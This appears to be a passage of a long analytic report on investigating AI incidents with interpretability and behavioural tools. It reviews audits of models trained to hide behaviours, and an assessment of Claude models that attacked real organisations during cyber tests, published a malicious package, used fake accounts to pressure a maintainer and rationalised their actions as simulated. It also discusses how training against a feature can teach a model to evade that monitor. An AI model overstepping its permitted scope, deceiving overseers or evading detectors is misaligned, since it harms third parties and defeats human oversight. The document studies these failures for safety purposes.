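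The experts' answers had faults too. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in the Pythia-160M model as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, and when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent could therefore lose marks for a description more accurate than the published one.

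Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't rely on published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the network's output. They used this to score how well the agent grouped similar heads, from −1 to 1. For the gift task, random groups scored −0.28, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, and the experts' groups scored 0.21. The test can expose a bad grouping, but not whether the agent's description of a group is true.

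Although an incident has no published answer for an agent to recall, language models are trained on a lot of text about deceptive AI, so an agent could guess "deception" from a transcript as easily as Claude guessed the algorithm for the boxes.

### Models with a planted flaw

Researchers who plant a flaw in a model can check whether an agent diagnoses it correctly. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. Some flattered users, for example, and others faked solutions to impossible programming problems. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right, so a successful run could include nine wrong diagnoses.

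| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue many raw texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that supplies the first words of many replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools didn't examine the model's internals. Each used a second language model to write varied prompts, and without that second model the same techniques did no better than chat. Tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 points.

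Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they hadn't engaged in, and the agent followed these false leads. If the engineer's agent steered the coding agent in the same way and got the answer "I wanted to deceive the user", the steering might have caused the confession.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to use good evidence, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. In models that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Despite this strong hint, the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. In another case, agents had summaries that plainly described a model growing more enthusiastic over a conversation, but they misread this as sycophancy. In two-thirds of the runs that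 offered the basic version of text continuation, the agent never tried the tool at all.

Activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's activations, gave no clear overall gain. They were among the best of the tools that used activations, but they beat ordinary chat on only 8 of the 14 behaviours. A tool with no effect would do at least that well about 40% of the time. This count ignores the size of the differences, however. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle and in 1 of 16 without. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with the SAE and in 15 with each of two prompting tools. In a separate comparison, *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that oracles trained for narrow tasks matched linear probes but never significantly outperformed them.

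Agents also need a way to tell when an activation oracle's answer may be wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Galke Poech, 2026) notes that current oracles don't give confidence estimates with their answers, and compares five ways of adding them. For free-text answers, the most reliable method was to sample twenty answers and measure how much they agreed. An investigator agent that queries the oracle once and copies the answer into its report skips this check.

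In all these audits, the auditing agent had to discover what the model did wrong, whereas in an incident investigation the engineer already knows that the coding agent made a false report and wants to know why. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that narrow training may leave unusually clear traces in a model, and that the gap between tools and agents may shrink as agents improve.

### Biases that the model states openly

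An agent may succeed mainly because the cause appears in the text the model writes. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give biased answers to medical questions. One bias made the model diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, another made it choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third made it choose low doses for Asian patients. The researchers trained only the final answers, so any reasoning the models wrote out came from the original model's habits.

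An auditing agent then tried to identify the bias in each of 163 models. Its success without internal tools had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model's written reasoning used the bias. Some of that correlation may come from differences between the three biases, since the race bias was the easiest to find and the age bias the hardest. But it suggests that a good record on such audits is weak evidence that an agent can find the cause when a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal it, which is when investigators most want to examine its internals.

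Tools that work on the model's internals didn't reliably fill this gap. The agent could use honesty steering, SAE features and a method related to the logit lens. All three helped it find the race bias, but steering made it worse at finding the age bias.

The results also depend on how researchers make the flawed models. In 19 models with harmless quirks, Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens recovered the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Careless training can therefore make a tool look worse than it would on a realistic model. For some biases the relationship was reversed, so investigators can't apply a simple correction.

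### Correct facts in a wrong explanation

A language model can also go wrong at the last step, when it turns correct evidence into an explanation. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) studied this in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, using a program that adjusts electricity generation to follow demand in Germany. They picked cases where the program had moved generation in the opposite direction to the next change in demand, although its own planner had rated an action in the right direction as better. They asked three language models to explain each action.

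| Language model | Wrong actions it justified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 of 20 | 58–92% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 of 20 | 58–92% |
| Gemini | 19 of 20 | 76–99% |

The intervals are too wide to rank the models, but each justified wrong actions more often than not.

The demand figures and forecasts in these explanations were correct, so checking the numbers would not reveal the error. The models presented the action as a sensible way to save costs, smooth out demand or follow the forecast, but the program had chosen it by scoring its options with a formula. The models never saw the scores. They worked out reasons that could have justified the action and reported them as the program's reasons.

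The rates probably overstate the problem. Raval and colleagues asked the models to explain why the program chose the action, which implies that there was a good reason. The models didn't have the scores, so they couldn't know that the program had rated another option higher. The 20 cases all came from about eight days of data, and Raval and colleagues didn't record exactly how they chose them. The models are also old now. But many investigators would write a similar prompt, such as "Explain why the agent lied about the tests", which already contains a diagnosis. Raval and colleagues suggest asking instead whether the evidence justifies the action, and having the model compare the action with the best alternative, though they haven't tested either change.

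### A model that analysed its own transcripts

In the summer of 2026, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. They delegated most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which looked for patterns and picked out passages for people to inspect.

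METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes these automated analysts as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Checking their work was hard because people struggled to interpret both the transcripts and the agents' analyses of them. In one search, Sol found 96 transcripts with faked tool outputs, but the researchers then came across several cases it had missed, so they treat 96 as an undercount.

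Sol was also one of the models under investigation. The main one was an unreleased OpenAI model, but Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. A model that judges its own transcripts, or those of a closely related model, may accept the same excuses as the model that acted. In one case, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change with an innocent description. The analyst that wrote this up didn't make clear that it was deceptive, which the researchers considered substantially misleading. A second analyst reviewed the account and wrote that it might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change. The researchers saw no specific evidence that either analyst had played down the behaviour on purpose.

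The case suggests that a second opinion from the same model is a poor check, since both analysts were too lenient. But it doesn't show that using the same model was the reason. An unrelated model might have made the same mistake, and METR doesn't report a comparison.

The researchers could verify some of the results. For example, they had reconstructed the times of the agents' actions, and OpenAI supplied 20 exact times to compare them with. They had nothing similar for checking the agents' motives. They also couldn't test an explanation by rerunning the main model with an edited prompt, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. Delegating was still reasonable, because otherwise most of the transcripts would have gone unread.

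If the engineer uses a model related to the coding agent to analyse its transcript, she can test whether that model is lenient towards the agent. She could give the model two versions of the transcript, one attributing the false report to the coding agent and the other to a human contractor, and run it 50 times on each. If it labels the report deceptive in 40 of the contractor runs but only 15 of the agent runs, she should not rely on its account of the agent's motives. She should then run the same comparison with a model from another developer, which may be just as lenient.

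## Interpretability evidence in Anthropic's 2026 incident assessment

In the Hugging Face case, METR's team couldn't rerun the main model. When Anthropic investigated four incidents involving its own models, it could both rerun them and read their activations. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026), applies both methods to the same transcripts, so readers can judge how much the activation readings add.

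All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests from one outside partner. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional target and was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system and stopped after it recognised a real company's name. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's machine after trying and failing to abandon its task. Anthropic has studied only the first three incidents in depth.

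### The account that Anthropic withdrew

In its first account of the incidents, on 30 July, Anthropic wrote that the models had acted "under the false belief that all accessible entities were intended to be in-scope". It considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, and reported no sign that a model had pursued a goal of its own. The post *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, on the forum LessWrong, treated this account as a defence of the models' behaviour.

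The evidence for the false belief was mostly the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5, for example, kept calling the internet a simulation. In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It still holds that the models were only trying to solve their tasks, but now attributes their behaviour to biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify their actions) and recklessness (continuing to try even when this could cause harm).

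One of Anthropic's automated monitors made a similar mistake when the company tested it on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because it concluded from the mentions of a simulation there that the actions were permitted.

### Words of doubt and readings of "real"

Anthropic used two tools to look for a difference between what the models wrote and what their activations contained. One was the natural language autoencoder (NLA), and the other was the template lens, or T-lens. For a given word w, the T-lens averages the activations that come just before that word in a large body of text:

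t_w = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n.

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations before n occurrences of the word. The T-lens measures how closely a new activation resembles this average. A high score for "probably" means the network is in a state like the one that usually precedes "probably".

In sentences where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the scores for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The sentences contained no hedging. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model may have had doubts it didn't write down.

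The assessment does not give the number of positions or a margin of error for this comparison. If positions were independent, each group would need about 590 for a gap of 3.4 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. The transcript is long enough that there may have been many more, but neighbouring positions are far from independent.

Even a reliable difference could have an innocent explanation. A model that sincerely believed it was 90% likely to be in a simulation might well be close to writing "this is probably simulated". The word "probably" also goes with guesses of all kinds, so a guess that some website belongs to an exercise might resemble the template more than a plain description of a file would. The assessment doesn't explain how Anthropic matched the control, so it's unclear whether the control rules this out.

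The NLA evidence covers the 234 actions for which the model explicitly referred to a simulation. In 44 of them (19%), the NLA's description included a signal that "this is real". The NLA might have been repeating the model's surrounding text, so Anthropic checked that this text neither used the word "real" nor questioned the simulation.

NLAs often make false claims, so this figure needs a control but has none. Anthropic could have counted the same signal in a test that really was simulated. If the signal appeared in 5% of actions there, about 12 of the 234 would be expected by chance, and 44 would be striking. If it appeared in 15%, about 35 would be expected, and chance alone would produce 44 or more about 6% of the time.

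The word "real" is also ambiguous. In one example, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, while the NLA described a real Stripe page that had just loaded. This could mean that the model represented the page as part of the real internet, or only as a working checkout rather than an error message. The tool outputs were full of realistic detail, so it would be surprising if none of it reached the activations. The NLA's description supports a claim about what information was present, but it doesn't show that the model concluded from it that it was harming someone.

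Anthropic regards agreement between the T-lens and the NLA as meaningful evidence that a concept was in the activations. But here the two tools point to different concepts, one to uncertainty and the other to something being real. They also read the same network, so the same thing can cause errors in both.

### Signs of rationalisation

Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points, asked the model whether it might be causing real harm, and applied the NLA to its answers. It looked at 2,430 answers in which the model described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. It sampled the NLA's descriptions of each answer five times and counted a signal as stable if at least three samples contained signs of rationalisation at ten or more tokens. 103 answers (4%) met this threshold. In one description, the model was "building a justification for continuing".

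Anthropic itself gives a benign reading of this result. The model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, and it would probably have continued with its task afterwards, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text. That description would fit a sincere argument as well as an insincere one.

Repeated sampling from the same verbaliser doesn't solve this problem or remove all random errors. If each sample had an independent 18% chance of falsely showing the signal, about 4% of answers would still pass the three-out-of-five rule.

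### A control group of unknown size

Anthropic used a control when it looked for rationalisation in the internal research model. It asked the model whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, the model indicated it would not, but in 210 of those it continued with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. The NLA gave a stable rationalisation signal in 10 of the 210.

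Anthropic checked whether this signal was spurious by examining answers in which the model acknowledged that its targets were real and chose to stop. It found no reliable signal in those answers and concluded that the model sometimes constructed justifications after the fact.

The assessment doesn't state how many answers were in this control group. If it consisted of the 15 that remain when 210 is subtracted from 225, finding no signal means very little. The rate in the continuing answers was 10/210, or 4.8%. If stopping answers had the same rate, the probability of finding no signal in 15 of them would be

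(1 − 10/210)¹⁵ = 0.48.

Even if the signal had nothing to do with continuing, it would therefore be absent from all 15 stopping answers about half the time. Zero out of 15 is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%, almost four times the rate in the continuing answers. Anthropic would need about 62 stopping answers for the probability of such an absence by chance to fall to 5%. It may have had that many, since it also asked other follow-up questions.

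A larger group would still not test the benign reading. An answer that ends in a decision to stop contains no argument for continuing, so an NLA that merely summarised the text would not describe a justification. Honest arguments for continuing would be a better control. Anthropic could run the same model in a test that really is isolated from the internet, ask the same question, and collect the answers in which the model correctly argues that the target is simulated. If the NLA also labelled 5% of those arguments as rationalisations, the 10 in 210 would not be evidence of insincerity.

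The NLA also consistently signalled rationalisation at one point in the research model's original transcript, where the model had established that its internet access was real but kept constructing reasons to carry on. Elsewhere in the model's reasoning, the tools found no hidden doubts or unstated belief that the environment was real. This null result is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't report how often its tools detect such beliefs when they exist.

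Anthropic calls the internal evidence on both models only "weakly suggestive". That seems fair for Mythos 5's hidden doubts but is somewhat generous for the rationalisation counts, which have no control to distinguish dishonest arguments from honest ones.

### The same evidence in and out of context

The behavioural evidence of bias is much stronger. Anthropic showed each tool output from the Mythos 5 transcript to a separate instance of the model, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. These instances classified 79% of the outputs as real. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly described outputs as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described them as simulated in 72% and didn't address the question in the other 27%.

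This comparison is slightly uneven because the separate instances had to answer a question that the original could ignore. That explains little of the gap, though, because the original chose "real" for only about 1.5% of the actions where it took a position.

A better objection is that the original model had reason to expect a simulation, because its instructions said so. A model with those instructions should need more evidence, but each new piece should still make it more confident that the internet is real. Suppose it began with a 1% probability that the internet was real, and each new observation was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven independent observations, the probability would be 56%. Mythos 5 received far more than seven, although not all were independent, yet it became less willing to acknowledge real-world effects as it went on. It acknowledged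 them in about 88% of its answers to follow-up questions shortly after it settled on its plan, and in almost none by the time it published the package.

The research model showed a smaller gap. Separate instances classified 66% of its observations as signs of a real system, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. When Anthropic asked it about this, every answer included an admission of at least some bias.

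### Reruns with edited evidence

To test whether Mythos 5's apparent belief that it was in a simulation affected its actions, Anthropic resampled the model from two early points in the transcript with edited tool outputs. At the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, it said the target might be real in about 11% of runs, which rose to 88% when the outputs showed signs of a real system. But it took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of runs regardless of the evidence it saw.

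A plain statement worked much better than these hints. When Anthropic added a line to a tool output identifying the server as a live host on the public internet, the model never made the original upload, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

This last result is evidence against reading the NLA's "real" signals as a sign that Mythos 5 knew the truth all along and didn't care. If it had already been certain, the added line would have contained no new information and should have changed little. The test isn't conclusive, because the line might have worked as an implicit warning instead of as information. But the results fit better with a model that had some doubt, interpreted it in favour of its plan, and stopped only when the evidence ruled that interpretation out.

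A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model took three turns in between. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects it contributed to the biased reasoning.

The other two models responded to different information. At the point where the research model had originally backed away, it backed away again in 5.5% of reruns. This rate fell to 0% when Anthropic made the company look fictitious, and rose to 100% when Anthropic started the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. A neutral opening also raised the rate, to 14%, so part of the increase may come from inserting any text at all.

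Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real, and adding a record showing that the company had existed for years hardly changed its behaviour. It acted against the target in 69% of unedited reruns and 67% of reruns with the record. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. The July account was therefore partly right about Opus 4.7, because the model does seem to have mistakenly assumed that the target was in scope. But failing to check that assumption was reckless.

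These reruns also have weaknesses. Another Claude model simulated the tool outputs in the longer ones, and the model being tested began with a transcript that already contained its earlier actions. Language models also graded many of the results. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both conditions. The edited reruns are such comparisons, but the 44 of 234 is a single rate with nothing to compare it to.

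### Using reruns to check the internal readings

Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than resampling or interpretability because researchers have more experience interpreting the first two. That experience is a reasonable consideration, but the July account relied on written reasoning and was wrong. A rerun that changes the suspected cause is better evidence of what caused an action than the model's own explanation.

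Anthropic could also have used the edited reruns to test the NLA. They included versions of the same moment with real-looking evidence, fake-looking evidence and a plain statement that the server was live. If the "this is real" signal reflects what the model takes its situation to be, it should become less common with the fake-looking evidence, more common with the real-looking evidence and most common with the plain statement. If it stayed at about 19% in all three, it would be responding to something else, such as the names of well-known websites. The assessment reports no such comparison and no experiment that changed the activations themselves, so the internal evidence doesn't show that hidden doubts affected any action.

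### A second incident with the same model

A separate incident provides a partial outside check. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in July, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). This test deliberately included internet access. In the worst case, as AISI (2026) describes it, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

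In this case, the model wrote down the kind of thought that Anthropic had looked for in its activations. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real". The model apparently still treated the developers as part of the exercise. This makes unwritten doubts in the PyPI incident more plausible, but it also shows that a model can write such doubts down.

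The reruns of this incident limit what the September results can support. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the figure fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's notes beforehand to warn that real people could be harmed. But once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, or 5% when given explicit evidence that the developers were real. The plain statement that worked in the PyPI reruns came before the model had published anything, so it might have failed later.

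The two organisations also disagree about why newer models behaved better in this scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the competing explanations as improved training and awareness of being tested. The same difficulty had arisen in Anthropic's September assessment, which used a simulated version of the PyPI scenario. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. A validated internal measure of whether a model takes its situation to be a test would be valuable, because the two explanations can't be distinguished from the model's behaviour.

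### Conclusions that need no internal evidence

Without the T-lens and NLA results, most of the September assessment would still stand.

| Conclusion | Behavioural evidence | What the internal evidence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 was biased towards seeing a simulation | It judged 79% of outputs real in isolation and about 1% in context | Little |
| Hints that the internet was real didn't deter it | Its actions hardly changed when the evidence did | Nothing |
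| It was less confident than it claimed | Its answers contradicted each other, and it admitted possible harm more often in "private" notes (27% against 13%) | Weak support |
| The research model knowingly rationalised | It conceded bias when asked, which doesn't show that it knew at the time | Weak support, with a doubtful control |
| Opus 4.7 assumed it had permission | Notices about permission changed its behaviour, and evidence that the company was real did not | Nothing |

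The internal evidence matters only for the third and fourth conclusions, which concern sincerity. Readers are also most likely to repeat these two as "the model knew". Contradictory answers show that the model wasn't reporting one fixed belief, but a model whose answers depend on a question's wording could produce them. Neither the internal evidence nor the contradictory answers establish that Mythos 5 was deliberately misleading anyone, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it was.

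### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. Its classifiers flagged mild forms in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in the process. Because the rate didn't rise, Anthropic infers that training did not directly reward biased reasoning. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model's reasoning excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that a website was simulated. The website really was simulated in those episodes, so training may have made this the model's default conclusion when it was uncertain.

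The best evidence about origin comes from comparing two versions of the model. Both started from the same checkpoint partway through training, but one received more exercises that reward a model for accepting legitimate limits. That version averaged 2.8 in simulated tests and the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, on a scale from 1 to 10 where higher scores mean more biased reasoning. Anthropic had removed early exercises of this kind from the final model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers the removal a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. The comparison tests a suspected cause by changing the training, which reading the finished model's activations can't do, but it doesn't show that the extra exercises would have prevented the PyPI incident.

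On 10 September Anthropic corrected two details of the events, neither of which affects the internal evidence. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also wants outside researchers in such cases to be able to run the models themselves, search the training data, and ideally test the effect of removing parts of it.

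Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its interpretation of the model's words, but they would need access to the model's activations to check the T-lens and NLA results. METR could begin by asking how many answers were in the research model's control group, and how often the NLA outputs "this is real" when a model is in a simulation.

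## Fixes aimed at a feature that leave the cause in place

Anthropic linked part of Mythos 5's misalignment to its removal of some training exercises, so the obvious remedy is to restore them. The engineer attributes the coding agent's false report to a feature, so she will probably want to change that feature rather than the training. Her fix may rely on only part of her explanation, and it can work on the incident transcript even if the explanation is wrong.

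### What each kind of fix takes for granted

| Fix | What the engineer does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Steering or ablation | Weakens the "deception" feature, or sets it to zero, whenever the agent runs | Cause: weakening the feature prevents false reports on future prompts too |
| Weight editing | Changes the weights in the layer where the tendency seems to be stored | Cause, and that an edit in this layer is enough |
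| Training against the feature | Trains the agent further, with a penalty on the feature's activity | Cause, that the feature keeps its meaning during training, and that no other feature can take over |
| Changing the data or environment | Removes the examples or tasks that rewarded false reports, then retrains | Origin |

Evidence that information is present in the activations may be enough to build an alarm, but it doesn't support any of these fixes. An accurate label matters mostly for predicting side effects. If the "deception" feature actually responds to every kind of test report, removing it could spoil the honest reports too. A fix can work even if the agent didn't use the feature during the incident, because steering can act through a pathway that was inactive at the time. A successful fix is therefore weak evidence for the explanation behind it.

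Changing the training data doesn't require claims about features, but it does require good evidence of where the behavior came from. Anthropic had some evidence that faulty translated prompts, which it suspected as the cause, led to Claude's Russian answers, but nobody has such evidence for the coding agent.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers have studied weight editing mostly by editing facts. In causal tracing, they give a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and add noise to the landmark's name, which in one case lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restore the original activations in a few layers at a time and infer that the layers that bring back most of the lost probability store the fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues used such results to choose which layer to edit with ROME, a method that overwrites a fact by changing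 one MLP layer.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this choice on 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew. In layer 6, which ROME normally edits, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to overwrite (correlation −0.13). In most other layers, the two were hardly related. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

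Edit success varied little in that comparison, which left little variation for tracing to explain. ROME scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing a fact, where success varied more, and tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. In their view, tracing and editing are ways to answer different questions, and a successful edit in a layer doesn't confirm that the fact was stored there.

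Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthfulness. They used probes to pick the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Simple steering at those heads made the model more truthful, and steering at random heads usually did nothing. This seemingly strong evidence for the location weakened when they used training to find the best possible edit at each location. Sixteen random heads then often worked as well as the chosen ones, and five of 24 single heads picked at random were enough by themselves. The probe-chosen heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions.

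### Locations that matter for removal

The best reply to these results is that some methods of locating a fact are better than others. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that causal tracing favours components that turn a fact into an answer, because it measures effects on the output. They instead searched for the earlier MLP layers that look the fact up. They then edited three language models to change the sport associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes, modifying either only the lookup layers or only the components that causal tracing had chosen.

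To test whether the edits had removed the old facts, the researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited using causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts, compared with about 20% for models edited in the lookup layers. After the causal tracing edits, probes on the early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly. The advantage of editing the lookup layers is less certain for other kinds of facts, because relearning in the other editing tasks was either too easy or too hard to show a difference between the methods.

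These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who measured whether an edit changed the model's answer. An edit in the wrong place can change the answer, but the old fact is more likely to come back.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this with facts whose location they had fixed beforehand. They trained models on the personal details of invented people and let each group of profiles change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied methods meant to make the models forget some of the profiles. For email addresses in the smaller model, the SimNPO method suppressed the answers almost as well as an "oracle" method that was given the weights to change. But SimNPO's localisation score, which measures how well its changes targeted the right weights, was 0.515, barely above the chance level of 0.5, while the oracle's was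 0.915.

The oracle's model leaked the fewest of the forgotten email addresses after further training on other people's details. Models edited with two methods that try to locate information before changing it leaked many. For numerical details, SimNPO resisted this attack as well as the oracle did, so precision didn't always matter. Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary models may not store memories in such well-defined places. A tendency to misreport tests could be even more spread out than an email address.

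If the engineer edits the agent's weights, she should also recheck her tools. Friedman and Song's edits to single facts made an existing transcoder unreliable on those facts.

### Acting on features

An SAE lets an engineer change specific features rather than a whole layer. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers find features that are active on texts about an unwanted topic, then scale those features while the model runs. This leaves the weights unchanged, so it suppresses the knowledge without removing it, and anyone who runs the model without the intervention gets the knowledge back. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) notes that unlearning methods in general also tend to harm performance in related domains.

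The most encouraging results concern emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated prompts. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers compared GPT-4o's SAE features before and after such training. They steered with the 1,000 features that had increased the most and kept the ten with the strongest effects. Strengthening one of these, the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the retrained models. They chose steering strengths that left at most 10% of answers incoherent, which would be a serious drawback in a product.

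*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models close to their original rates. These experiments support a causal claim better than most, because steering the features both raised and lowered misalignment, and did so in several models.

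Other researchers have tried to stop the problem during training. Casademunt and colleagues proposed one such method, concept ablation fine-tuning, in 2025. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, selected 20 features that could both cause and reverse misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B, then penalised any increase in them while training the model to give bad advice. For features that rise with misalignment, the training loss was

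L = L_task + λ Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ,base)²,

where zₖ is the strength of feature k in the model being trained, zₖ,base is its strength in the original model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If a listed feature rises from 1 to 3, it adds 4λ to the loss. An unlisted feature can rise by the same amount at no cost.

One setting of the penalty strength, λ, cut emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad advice. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. Penalising random features, or just those that had changed most, worked less well or not at all. The narrow task was to give bad advice, so the method deliberately left that behaviour in place and only limited its spread.

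### How a penalty can teach avoidance

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training for more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty, even when they froze all the layers after the one they were monitoring. In that same layer they found new features that could steer the misalignment, and penalising these as well kept it lower. Further training had most likely produced the same behaviour through features that the original penalty didn't cover.

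The same thing could happen whenever developers train against an internal signal. If training penalises the "deception" feature, the agent can lower the penalty equally well by making fewer false reports or by making them without activating the feature. In the second case the engineer is worse off than before, because the false reports continue and the engineer can no longer use the feature to detect them.

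The strength of this pressure depends on the rest of the training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept rewarding bad advice, so training kept pushing the model to produce it by another route. If nothing in the agent's training rewards false reports, the pressure should be much weaker. The engineer can keep a second detector that plays no part in training or in choosing between versions of the agent. If the penalised feature stops activating while that detector stays active, she has reason to suspect that the behaviour now bypasses the feature.

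### Removal and suppression on familiar prompts

A fix removes a behaviour if the model can no longer easily produce it, and suppresses it if the model still has the means to produce it but certain prompts no longer trigger them. Either kind of fix makes the false reports disappear on the incident prompts, so passing that test isn't evidence of removal rather than suppression, however many times the engineer repeats it.

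In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chats. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When the system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data, 22.3% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code.

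A second fix, further training on harmless chats, worked much better. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, training on just 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and training on 120 examples of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice ended up more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so some effect of the original training probably remained. Dubiński and colleagues found that even after training on 10,000 harmless chats, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned with the Python prompt, about ten times the rate without it.

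Apparent repairs can also have a trivial cause. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign models almost at once, but differences in response length largely explained this. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign models.

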